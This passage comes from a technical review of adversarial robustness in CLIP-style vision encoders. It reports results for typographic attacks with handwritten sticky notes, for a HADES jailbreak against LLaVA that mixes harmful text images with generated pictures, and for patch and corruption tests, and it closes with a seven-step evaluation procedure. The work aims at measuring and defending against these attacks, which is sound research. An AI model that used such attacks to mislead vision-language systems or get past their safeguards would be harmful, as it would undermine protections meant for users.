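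Clean-feature matching improves clean accuracy here but reduces robustness. In a test with an earlier form of the rank loss, adding clean-feature matching raised clean accuracy on MSLS from 50.0% to 60.4% and lowered accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 19.8% to 10.3%.

### Written words in the picture

CLIP often labels an image by a written word instead of the object beside it. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. The 1,162 photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each photo has a version with the writing covered and another with the word added digitally. The model chooses between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

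| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, ViT-B/32 | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Across 99 encoders like CLIP, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The attack requires no access to the model and no computation. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses printed stickers in the same way to test household robots that rely on CLIP.

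There is little reason to expect anchoring to protect against misleading words in a photo, such as a note reading "taxi" on a clock. The note is part of the unaltered photo, so if CLIP matches the photo to "taxi", FARE trains the new encoder to do the same. TeCoA's label would be correct for such a photo, but its training attacks change pixels by a few brightness levels and don't add words.

Added words also seem to act on a different part of the network than pixel attacks do. Nie and colleagues found that most robustness to pixel attacks comes from the first layers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of added words to particular attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers, which pass information about written words to the class token. Switching off these heads, without any fine-tuning, improved accuracy by up to 22% on ImageNet pictures with added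 words and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

The closest test of anchored encoders used HADES, an attack that combines an image of harmful text with a harmful generated picture. Malik and colleagues found that HADES succeeded against LLaVA 62.4% of the time with the original CLIP, 55.9% with FARE, and 48.1% with the billion-parameter encoder. FARE helped a little, but far less than it does against small pixel changes. The generated picture makes it hard to isolate the effect of the words.

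### Patches and bad weather

The perturbation budget also doesn't describe a sticker or printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. In the earlier weighted-sum example, changing every pixel value by 2/255 raised the sum by about 1.2. A 32-by-32 patch covers only 2% of the same image, but changing its pixels from mid-grey to black or white can raise the sum by about 1.5. Training against small changes everywhere therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a patch. Kira and colleagues explicitly leave patches out of their tests, and TeCoA, FARE and AGFT train only against changes within a per-pixel budget.

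Ordinary image damage can also be a problem. Malik and colleagues applied corruptions to COCO images at five levels of severity and measured the percentage drop in LLaVA's caption score from the mildest level to the most severe.

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE (4/255) | Billion-parameter encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 56.7 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 25.4 |
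| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 27.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Malik and colleagues suggest that brief adversarial fine-tuning damages CLIP's ability to generalise. A simpler explanation for the results on fog and low contrast may be that adversarial training rewards an encoder for ignoring faint differences between pixels, and these corruptions make most of the picture faint. This would explain why the large encoder performs better on snow and noise but still fails on low contrast. JPEG compression mostly makes small changes, which robust encoders handle well.

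### A test procedure

The encoder's confidence is a poor warning sign. In tests by Cui and colleagues, an attack at 1/255 lowered TeCoA's accuracy by 18 points but its average confidence only from 54% to 51%. The following tests are more likely to reveal a failure.

1. Attack the final system, including any correction step and every encoder it uses. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both their robust encoder and the original CLIP, its caption score at 4/255 fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. If users write the texts, attack those too, first alone and then together with the image.

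2. Use both label-based attacks, like the one in TeCoA's training, and label-free attacks, like the one in FARE's. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Cui and colleagues also report an average over 15 attack settings, 52.3% for AGFT, but the individual results range from 42.8% to 60.4%. The lowest is the best estimate of the true robustness, and it may still be too high.

3. Increase the budget from zero and plot the accuracy. AGFT's results look healthy: 61.4% on clean images, then 46.6%, 29.8%, 16.6% and 8.9% at 1/255 to 4/255. If accuracy rises at any step, the attack is faulty. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that TeCoA scored 17.2% on clean scenes and 17.8% on attacked ones, so its figures for TeCoA are unreliable, as were some of those for RLBind and for Liao and colleagues' correction heads. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture plain grey,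 so no encoder should beat a constant answer. More attack steps and random restarts should make little difference. Kira and colleagues used five times as many steps, and the result didn't change.

4. Use the same test images for every method, and give older methods good training settings, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* did for TeCoA. With shared images, a McNemar test can compare two methods using only the images on which they disagree. Suppose method A leads by two points on 1,000 images. If A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the counts are 30 and 10, the lead is the same but the probability is about 0.2%. The test doesn't cover variation between training runs, so train each method more than once.

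5. Remove the anchor term and train again. Compare the two versions at equal clean accuracy, because removing the term may simply exchange clean accuracy for robustness. Kira and colleagues plotted both quantities throughout training. At a clean loss of up to ten points, ordinary adversarial training reached a robust score of only 21.7, while ARAFT reached 47.3 with a loss of 4.6 points.

6. Replace the anchors with random ones. Swapping the texts between classes keeps their spacing but removes their meaning, and random vectors with the same average cosine are another option. An encoder trained this way can't classify by name, so give both versions a few example images of each class or train a linear layer on each. For captions, assign each image the caption of another. If robustness stays the same, the meaning of the text wasn't responsible for it.

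7. Test on distant domains and list each dataset separately, next to the score for guessing. Include satellite images, medical images and the user's own pictures, along with fog, low contrast and patches. For written words, the SCAM photos provide matched clean and attacked versions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports how often the model names the written word as well as how often it names the object, which separates misreading from other errors. When the user has no labels, the nearest neighbours of each image still help. Kira and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of 256 images before and after fine-tuning and stopped training if the average overlap fell below 15%.
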